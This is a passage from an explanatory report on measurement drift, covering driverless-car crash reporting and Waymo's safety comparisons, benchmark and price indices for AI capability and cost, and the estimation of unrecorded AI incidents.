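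Even if every company complied, some of the editors' problems would remain. A company must still decide whether 700 agents in one attack make one report, and it can't report facts its logs don't contain. But a reporting law can define the unit to be counted, set a deadline and require companies to state how much they used the system. The deadline would reduce the delays that made the dates of the 2026 intrusions unclear, and the usage figures would provide the measure of exposure that press reports lack, as mileage does for crash reports from driverless cars.

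## Crash and takeover reports for driverless cars

In the United States, companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars drive, so analysts can calculate its crashes per mile and check the result against police records and insurance claims.

### Takeovers during testing

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to file yearly disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the human test driver takes over for safety. Companies also reported their test miles, so outsiders could rank them by miles per disengagement.

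That ranking was a poor guide to safety, because it depended on where a company tested and when it told its drivers to take over. Suppose two companies test the same software for 10,000 miles each. The first uses quiet suburban roads, where the software fails once every 5,000 miles, and its drivers take over only after a failure, so it reports 2 disengagements. The second uses a crowded city centre, where the software fails once every 500 miles. It reports 100 disengagements, 20 after failures and 80 because its drivers felt unsure. Those 80 takeovers make its record look worse, even though they made its tests safer. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, so they could record the same event differently.

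Takeover counts can leave out cases where a car gets help from a remote employee. Waymo explains that its cars can request information from a remote employee in unusual situations. If a test car can't handle some roadworks, the driver takes the wheel and the company records the takeover as a disengagement. A car with nobody inside can get information about the same roadworks from a remote employee and continue driving itself, which doesn't add to the count even though the car needed human help.

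California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says stakeholders wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations". Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

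Reports of immobilised vehicles should show some cases where remote help failed, but not those where it worked. The new measure still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether a system failure caused a takeover. A driver who steps in before the software has clearly failed may prevent a crash without creating a report.

### The federal order and its 2025 amendment

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact. It also covers more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies that don't report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

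NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. For driverless cars, companies now have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle needs a tow. They report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists several changes from the previous version.

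| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for fatal crashes | One day | Five days |
| Crashes with minor damage only | Any damage counts | Damage must exceed $1,000, unless the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Crashes that concern several companies | Each company reports | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |
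| Months without a crash | Companies still file a report | No report |

A crash that causes $600 of damage no longer has to be reported if another driver bumps into a stationary driverless car, but it still does if the driverless car bumps into someone else. This makes the count a better measure of the cars' own mistakes, but counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Suppose a fleet's crashes used to produce 100 reports a month, including 15 duplicates and 20 minor bumps by other drivers. The same crashes would now produce 65 reports, a fall of 35%.

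Very minor crashes are common enough to affect the crash counts. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported under the order, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA keeps its data from before and after the amendment in separate files.

Analysts can get a more consistent series by counting only outcomes that both versions of the order cover, such as airbag deployments. Injury counts are less reliable. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended order doesn't quite require this. If another driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi, causing $800 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck, the company apparently doesn't have to report the crash unless someone goes to hospital or it meets another reporting condition. Waymo may report such cases anyway, but if it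 stopped, its reported injury rate would fall without any gain in safety.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's research team has published two peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing its cars with human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes than human drivers. Their 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

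Waymo updates these results on its website using the same basic method. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own counts.

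| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

An earlier copy of Waymo's figures, which ends in December 2025, also implies three crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo therefore recorded no new ones over the next 100 million miles, compared with about 20 expected at the human rate. Waymo's count could still rise, because it classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains one.

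### Human crashes that nobody reports

Waymo reports many crashes that a human driver would never mention to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes among human drivers go unreported. Waymo's researchers correct for this with

corrected human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

The police-reported human rate behind Waymo's latest comparison is about 2.57 injury crashes per million miles, and dividing it by 0.68 corrects it to 3.77. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, so the correction raises the ratio of the human rate to Waymo's from 3.8 to 5.6.

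The true share is uncertain, partly because it varies by location and Waymo uses a national estimate. The table shows how much the result depends on this share.

| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human rate per million miles | Reduction for Waymo | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.57 | 74% | 513 |
| 20% | 3.21 | 79% | 687 |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% | 1,210 |

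Waymo's cars have a much lower injury rate than human drivers even without the correction for unreported human crashes, but the number of crashes avoided is less certain. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It assumed one injured person per crash and called that assumption conservative. However, 328 of the 841 avoided crashes come from the correction, so "at least" is too strong.

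The correction for unreported crashes is much larger for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's website gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and almost 70% in another, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5 or 3.3. A comparison of all crashes would depend heavily on which figure is used, which is a good reason to focus on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

### Differences in roads, hours and units

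Human drivers in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could therefore have more crashes per mile without driving any worse. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human rates by where its cars drive. It also excludes motorways from both the human and Waymo rates.

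Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the hours its cars drive because the official mileage data are yearly averages. The comparison understates its cars' advantage if they do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

Analysts comparing Waymo with human drivers also have to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts each Waymo car in a crash. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the number of crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

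Waymo cars drive empty between rides, which can lower injury counts because nobody is inside to be hurt. But an empty car's airbags still deploy in a severe crash, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably don't explain most of the difference.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re compared third-party liability claims, which people make against the insurer of the driver they blame, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. These claims are a partly independent check because claimants don't rely on Waymo's crash reports or the police. They also partly reflect fault, which the crash rates don't measure. Swiss Re adjusted the human claim rates for the zip codes where Waymo's cars operate.

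In a peer-reviewed 2024 paper in *Heliyon*, Di Lillo and colleagues found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles. The absence of injury claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fleet with a true rate of 0.8 injury claims per million miles would have about a one in twenty chance of none over that distance.

The follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Both differences were statistically significant. Waymo's website still describes this study as under peer review.

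The second study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, to address the objection that older cars lack modern safety features. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age accounts for little of the difference.

Swiss Re worked with Waymo on both studies. Three of the first paper's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's 2024 crash comparison. The insurance claims are a separate source of data, but the research isn't independent of Waymo.

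### Independent analyses

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. Its researchers counted only the Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police, instead of raising the human crash rate to include unreported crashes. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

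Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles through the end of 2024. Chance variation in that count alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 60–76% for the reduction in crash rate. The result may understate the reduction, because people don't report every crash.

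IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own results. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was the exception to the lower crash rate. Waymo had driven few miles there by 2024, and its latest figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in the city.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't rely on company mileage figures. If driverless cars reduce intersection crashes more than other crashes, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their total. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with Waymo's. This agreement supports the pattern across crash types, but it can't show how far the overall crash rate fell, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash doubled.

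Waymo's crash record doesn't represent those of other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a significantly higher rate than the human drivers over about 750,000 miles. A crash rate combining the two companies would have depended on how many miles each drove.

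### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's involvement remains a concern even in the independent work, because the IIHS researchers relied on the company's mileage figures. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) notes that no other company's mileage was available. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, every crash rate would be about 9% too low, but correcting the error would only change an 82% reduction to 80%. Waymo also publishes its data for others to check, and withholding a reportable crash would expose it to federal penalties.

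Waymo combines all its driverless miles since the service began, including those driven with older software, arguing that dividing them would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. But a cumulative rate changes slowly when new problems arise. If an update doubled the injury rate over the next 10 million miles, the cumulative rate would rise by less than 4%. Anyone monitoring the current software needs rates for recent miles, even though they are less precise.

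Remote assistance affects crash rates and disengagement counts differently. A crash rate includes every crash, whether or not a remote employee helped, so it measures the safety of the whole service, including its staff. Passengers and other road users care about that overall safety, but the rate doesn't show how well the software would drive alone.

Quartz (2026) reports two other limits that analysts have raised: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The results therefore can't be extended to country roads or snow. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on comparable roads. A fleet that was no safer would average 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and would have about a 7% chance of having none.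 Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reduction in serious injuries on real roads is stronger evidence, because the company doesn't control how other drivers behave there. But serious injuries are a proxy for deaths, and a rare software fault might cause a fatal crash without showing up in the injury counts first.

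## Detecting drift in measures of capability and cost

Analysts could check Waymo's crash rate against insurance claims. Few such separate records exist for AI capability or cost, so analysts mostly have to detect drift by comparing newer models with older ones, or one measure with another.

### Testing an old relation on newer models

To check a proxy for drift, an analyst can fit it to its target on earlier models and use the same line to predict later ones. Errors scattered on both sides of the line show only that the proxy is imprecise, but errors mostly on one side are a sign of drift. Hacche's forecasts of the M3 money supply, for example, were almost always too low.

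Suppose scores on a test used to rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and an analyst applies this trend to five new models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| 10^24.5 | 45 | 51 | +6 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| 10^25.5 | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 65 | +5 |

The average error is +5 points. Errors of +3, −6, +4, −7 and +5 would be just as large on average if their signs were ignored, but their mean is −0.2, which would not suggest drift. On this line, 5 points equal half an order of magnitude of compute, so the new models need only about 32% of the compute that the line predicts for the same score.

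If each model were equally likely to land above or below the line, all five would land on the same side about 1 time in 16. The real chance is higher, because models from one developer share methods and a mistake in the original line shifts every prediction in the same direction. An analyst therefore needs many models from several developers to detect drift.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested for drift using thousands of open models. To estimate the score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, they fitted a boundary that 98% of models should fall below, instead of an average line. They fitted it on models from one period and tested it on models from the next, in three steps from mid-2024 to March 2025.

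On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, where more new models than expected scored above the boundary in the earliest comparison. IFEval, a test of following instructions, showed a smaller shift.

The 2-point margin is less strict than it sounds. At most 100% of models can fall below the boundary, so the error can never exceed +2 points. An error of −2 points means that 4% of new models beat a boundary that only 2% should beat. Across all six benchmarks, the boundary missed its target by an average of 2.2 points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute.

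The two exceptions suggest that the drift came from post-training, because Zhang and colleagues counted only pre-training compute. On MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks, models that have had only pre-training already score close to the boundary. On the mathematics and instruction tests, where the relation drifted, they score far below it, so developers gain much more from post-training.

Re-testing can miss slow drift. If the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months, the line in the example shifts by only about 1.1 points a quarter, which is easy to mistake for noise, but by 13.5 points over three years. An analyst should therefore keep testing the oldest line as well as the latest one. Re-testing also covers only the range of compute that old and new models share, so it leaves out the largest new models.

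A model can also score above the old trend line because its developer found better methods or because the answers leaked into its training data, and the prediction errors alone aren't enough to tell which. Zhang and colleagues looked for inflated scores among leading models on a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear evidence of them.

### Combining training and inference compute

When developers replace training compute with inference compute, a line fitted to training compute alone will drift. One remedy is to count both:

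index = w₁ × log₁₀(training compute) + w₂ × log₁₀(inference compute)

The analyst sets the weights by finding pairs of models that reach the same score with different mixes of training and inference compute. If a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^k times as much inference compute to reach that score, the index is the same for both models only if w₁ = k × w₂. Setting w₁ to 1 makes w₂ equal to 1/k, and one unit of the index then equals a tenfold increase in training compute.

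Suppose k is 1.5. Model A took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 10^14 FLOP on each task, while model B took 10^25 and uses 10^15.5. Both have an index of 35.3, although A used ten times as much training compute. The analyst can then run the re-test with the index in place of training compute. If the errors no longer lean in one direction, substitution between the two kinds of compute probably caused the lean. If they still do, better methods or leaked answers are more likely causes.

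However, the weights depend on the task. The table compares the same two models on tasks with different exchange rates.

| Extra inference that makes up for ten times less training | Model ahead | Lead, in orders of magnitude of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (k = 1) | B | 0.5 |
| 32 times (k = 1.5) | Neither | 0 |
| 1,000 times (k = 3) | A | 0.5 |

No single pair of weights can produce all three answers. An index with k set to 1.5 would rate the models as equal on all three tasks, which is wrong for two of them. Even for a single task, the rate no longer applies once additional inference stops helping.

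Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, provide evidence that the rate differs between tasks. They estimated how fast benchmark scores improved over time, both with and without holding constant the cost of running the benchmark. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast when cost was held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition mathematics problems. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved results on those two benchmarks without directly raising the cost of each answer. They measured cost in dollars instead of FLOP, and more expensive models may also be better for other reasons, so the comparison shows that using one set of weights for all tasks is unsafe but doesn't establish what the right weights are.

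The effect of inference compute also depends on how a developer uses it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a search through steps that each require a skill. In this theory, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which supports using logarithms in the index. But the best way to use the compute, such as one long chain of reasoning or many separate attempts, depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. Two systems can therefore benefit differently from the same number of FLOP.

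An analyst can reduce the problem by estimating weights and reporting results separately for each kind of task. This requires inference data that developers rarely publish. It also means giving up a single figure for each model, because users choose how long a model reasons and each choice gives a different index.

### Testing whether benchmarks have changed

Leaked answers or deliberate practice can make a benchmark easier for newer models. Educational testers look for a similar problem by comparing two groups of students with the same overall ability and checking whether one group does better on a particular question. They call such a difference differential item functioning.

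For AI, the groups are older and newer models, and each benchmark plays the part of a question. The analyst estimates every model's capability from many benchmarks, then tests whether a term for newer models improves the prediction of their scores on one of them:

log-odds of score = a × (capability − difficulty − γ × newer) + error

Here a is the benchmark's slope, and "newer" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. If γ is zero, the benchmark is equally hard for both groups. Suppose an older and a newer model have the same estimated capability, but the older one scores 60% on a benchmark and the newer one 75%. With a slope of 1, γ is −0.69, so the benchmark is 0.69 units easier for the newer model.

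*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used this test to audit a capability scale built from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Few of the scale's 782 models were tested on the same benchmarks, so ten "anchor" benchmarks, used for both older and newer models, link the generations. Zhu fitted the anchors first and then held them fixed, so a fault in one affects the whole scale. Developers themselves had reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the other scores.

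Zhu preregistered a comparison of models released before and after each benchmark's publication. This is a good test for leaks, because a model can't have trained on questions that nobody had yet published. But most of the anchors were too old. None of the 215 scores on MMLU, a knowledge test from 2020, came from a model released before it, and only 7 of 255 on GPQA Diamond did. A useful anchor needs a long history, which leaves few or no earlier models to compare. The primary test could therefore cover only three of the ten anchors.

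A secondary test, also registered in advance, grouped models by year of release. Zhu could apply it to nine anchors and found that six behaved differently for models from different years: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and three older tests of science and common sense. Zhu first allowed for scores bunching near 100%, which can look like a difference between groups. All six p-values were about 0.001 or lower, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

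Leaked answers are a possible cause, but models from different years also differ in other ways, such as reasoning training, which may improve science answers more than other skills. Proving a leak requires evidence about particular questions, like the traces of memorised answers that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The test also has a more basic weakness, because it compares each benchmark with the others. If answers to all ten anchors had leaked equally, newer models would look more capable and no anchor would stand out. If most had leaked, a sound anchor might be the one that stood out. The four anchors that Zhu did not flag may also be unsound, because three of them showed a difference in the primary test, which could cover only those three.

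### Why rankings can survive when growth does not

Zhu re-estimated the scale without the six flagged anchors. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new ranks. But the scale was meant to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant capability, and that estimate changed a great deal.

A ranking gives the order of models but not the distances between them, which are needed to measure growth. If three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 on one scale and 1, 2 and 2.5 on another, both scales rank them in the same order, but total growth is 3 on the first and 1.5 on the second.

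In a price index, distances also determine what an improvement is worth:

price change at constant capability = change in average price − value of one unit of capability × rise in average capability

The value of a unit of capability comes from the difference in log price between weaker and stronger models on sale in the same period. Suppose two models' log prices differ by 1. A unit is worth 1 if the scale puts them one unit apart, but only 0.5 if a revised scale puts them two units apart, even though their order is the same. Under the revised scale, an average improvement of 1.5 units counts as a fall of 0.75 in log price instead of 1.5.

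Without the flagged anchors, the average capability of models on sale still rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over 18 months, but the estimated value of one standard deviation fell by about half in two of three versions of the analysis.

These versions differ in how they handle errors in the capability estimates. One treats each estimate as exact. Another, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. The version Zhu chose in advance draws 20 plausible capability values for each model and combines the results. Because the draws use test scores but not prices, they weaken the estimated link between capability and price.

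| Handling of errors | Annual price fall in logs, all ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.32 to 0.67), but the other two differences are. No version is clearly right, so the size of the price fall is more uncertain than any single interval suggests. The remaining anchors may also have faults, so the lower figures show how sensitive the result is rather than the true rate.

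The same problem applies to other capability scales. Zhu's estimates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, which supports the ECI's ranking of models but not its growth of 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI switched in November 2026 to a new statistical model that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Better estimates of uncertainty do not by themselves show whether a benchmark has become easier for newer models. Analysts who report growth should re-estimate the scale without suspect benchmarks and publish both growth rates.

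### Comparing two related measures

An analyst can detect drift by tracking the ratio of two measures that normally move together. Before starting, the analyst writes down why the two should be related and decides how large a change in the ratio calls for an investigation. The investigation then looks for the component that one measure includes and the other leaves out.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the ratio between them rose by about 77%. Computing capacity measures only arithmetic speed, while the agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures could be correct, but someone who used computing capacity to estimate how many agents could run would have underestimated the growth.

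The price of a token and the cost of a task are another useful pair, because

cost of a task = price per token × tokens per task

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, so each output token must have cost nearly three times as much. A buyer who watched only token prices would have seen an increase, even though the same result had become much cheaper.

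### Following models or following capability

Zhu compared two measures of token prices from January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 posted prices. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model for as long as it is on sale, fell by about 7% a year. An index that holds capability constant fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

The matched-model index and the price at constant capability diverge because improvements arrive in new models. Suppose a model costs $10, and a rival appears that would be worth $20 at existing prices but also costs $10. If the old model's price stays the same, the matched-model index doesn't move, even though buyers can now get the better model for half the price. In Zhu's data, the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, so the whole fall in price at constant capability came from better models.

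The timing supports this explanation. Half of the total decline occurred in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and small versions of GPT-5 in September. In both months, the prices of models already on sale barely changed. The index then did not fall between January and July 2026, so the annual rate of decline is a poor forecast.

The choice of price index affects economic statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows matched models when it measures consumer software prices. If spending on AI rose by 50% in a year and prices fell by 7%, the quantity bought would have risen by 61%. If prices fell by 40% instead, the quantity would have risen by 150%.

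A gap can also come from a change in the data. The first version of Zhu's paper used data through August 2026 and reported a faster annual fall of 0.73. Prices for every earlier month came from archived web pages, but the August prices came from live pages, which listed a different set of offers. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the fall in August reflected the new source, and ended the main analysis in July.

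The data do not establish that the price of a finished task fell. Of three versions of the index of this price, two rose and one fell, and all three intervals included zero. The most likely reason is poor data. A benchmarking firm measured each model's token use per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to all earlier months, so the index could not reflect any change in a model's own token use. The result is therefore compatible with a large fall in the price of tasks.

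### Why other studies find much larger falls

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate a fall of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The table gives all the results as the factor by which prices fall in a year.

| Study | What it prices | Which models it follows | Period | Yearly factor |
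|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | A token | Each model separately | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, constant capability | A token | All models on sale with benchmark scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 across versions) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of a benchmark | Those that no earlier model beat on both score and price | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
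| Emberson and Roodman | Reaching a given benchmark score | The cheapest option at each date | Since 2023 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, then estimated how the cost of reaching a constant score changed over time. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on any of five benchmarks, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token limits. Both approaches include savings that a price per token leaves out, such as those from a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer.

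Following only the best offers also makes the declines larger. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two. But this can't explain the whole difference from Zhu's results, because even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025. Savings in tokens would have to account for much of the rest, but Zhu's task data can't be used to test this because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options.

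The mix of models also has a large effect. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu estimated that token prices at constant capability fell sevenfold a year, or 21-fold a year when the most-used models were given more weight. The sample is small and comes from OpenRouter, where customers care about price, but it shows that even the price per token can fall very fast among some models.

Prices also fall faster for capabilities that have just become available. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a similar pattern in Emberson and Roodman's results, with costs falling by 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter after two years (about 5-fold a year). The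 first company to offer a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

A striking example can give a misleading impression of the average. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls a 725-fold decline. That is more than 80-fold a year, over six times the 13-fold average that Roodman and Bye report. They describe that average as covering five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that the data start in 2023 and that the earlier part is an extrapolation.

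Older estimates varied even more. Epoch AI had found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting the tokens that reasoning models use, starting a year or more later and including almost ten times as many models per benchmark. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that the cost of a correct answer roughly halved every few months on complex quantitative tasks. Halving every three months would be a 16-fold fall a year, while halving every six months would be a fourfold fall.

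Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. A company that always buys the newest model could therefore see its bill grow, even though last year's level of performance now costs a fraction of what it did.

Whether the cost of inference is a problem depends on what the same work would cost if people did it. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, compared the two costs. It found that time horizons grew just as fast when it counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human pay, which it varied from 1/4 to 1/32. Longer tasks cost more to run with AI, but they also cost more when people do them. This suggests that rising inference costs don't explain most of the growth in time horizons, although they may explain about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond.

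Comparing related measures does not reveal a fault they share. Gundlach and colleagues and Emberson and Roodman both used GPQA Diamond, one of the six anchors that Zhu flagged. If newer models score higher on it than their general ability warrants, the cost of a 75% score has fallen faster than the cost of that ability. Both studies' results on that benchmark would then overstate the decline in the cost of ability, even though they agree. A better check would use new questions that no developer could have seen and record, at each model's release, how many tokens it needs.

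## Detecting drift in incident counts

No complete list of AI harms exists, so analysts cannot check an incident count the way they can check an index of AI prices against the prices that companies post. Instead, they have to track the three factors that multiply to give the count: exposure, the harm rate and the chance that an incident is recorded.

Suppose use of AI systems doubles in a year, while the systems become safer and databases record a larger share of harms.

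| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million sessions) | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Harms per million sessions | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| Total harms | 2,000 | 2,000 | none |
| Chance of being recorded | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

The count doubles although total harm is unchanged and each session is half as risky. Dividing by exposure gives 0.1 recorded incidents per million sessions in both years, so an analyst who made only that correction would wrongly conclude that the systems had become no safer. To find the true change in the harm rate, the analyst needs to know how both exposure and recording changed.

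### The missing denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driverless cars are the exception, because companies report their mileage. For deepfakes, nobody has settled whether to count the files people make, the people who see them or the occasions when one could do harm. In hiring, almost every large American employer uses software to track applicants, but neither employers nor vendors have to disclose how many decisions AI shapes.

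Healthcare has better records, but there are several ways to calculate a rate of harm. A hospital could divide harms by AI outputs, by decisions clinicians make with AI advice, or by patient visits in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 such visits a year, 100 outputs per visit and 20 harms. That is 2 harms per 1,000 visits, or 20 per million outputs. If new software produces 300 outputs per visit and harms stay at 20, the rate per output falls by two thirds, although patients are no safer. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their record systems flagged them, which most do not. Even then, the rate would not show whether AI had caused the harms.

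Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, the research group MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact that aims to go beyond counting incidents. It estimates factors such as the rate of harm and the scale of deployment, then uses them to sort types of incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic. This sorting may need less precision than measuring a yearly trend, since an estimate of use that is wrong by a factor of two could still be good enough to tell a rare harm from an endemic one. Santoro's article only outlines the method and gives no estimated rates.

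### Estimating missing events from two lists

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many events nobody recorded. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. With incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both

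If list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150 and they share 60, then A contains 40% of the incidents on B. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, A also contains about 40% of the total, so the total is about 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. Together the lists contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing from both. Chance variation in the overlap gives a 95% interval of roughly 420 to 580 for the total.

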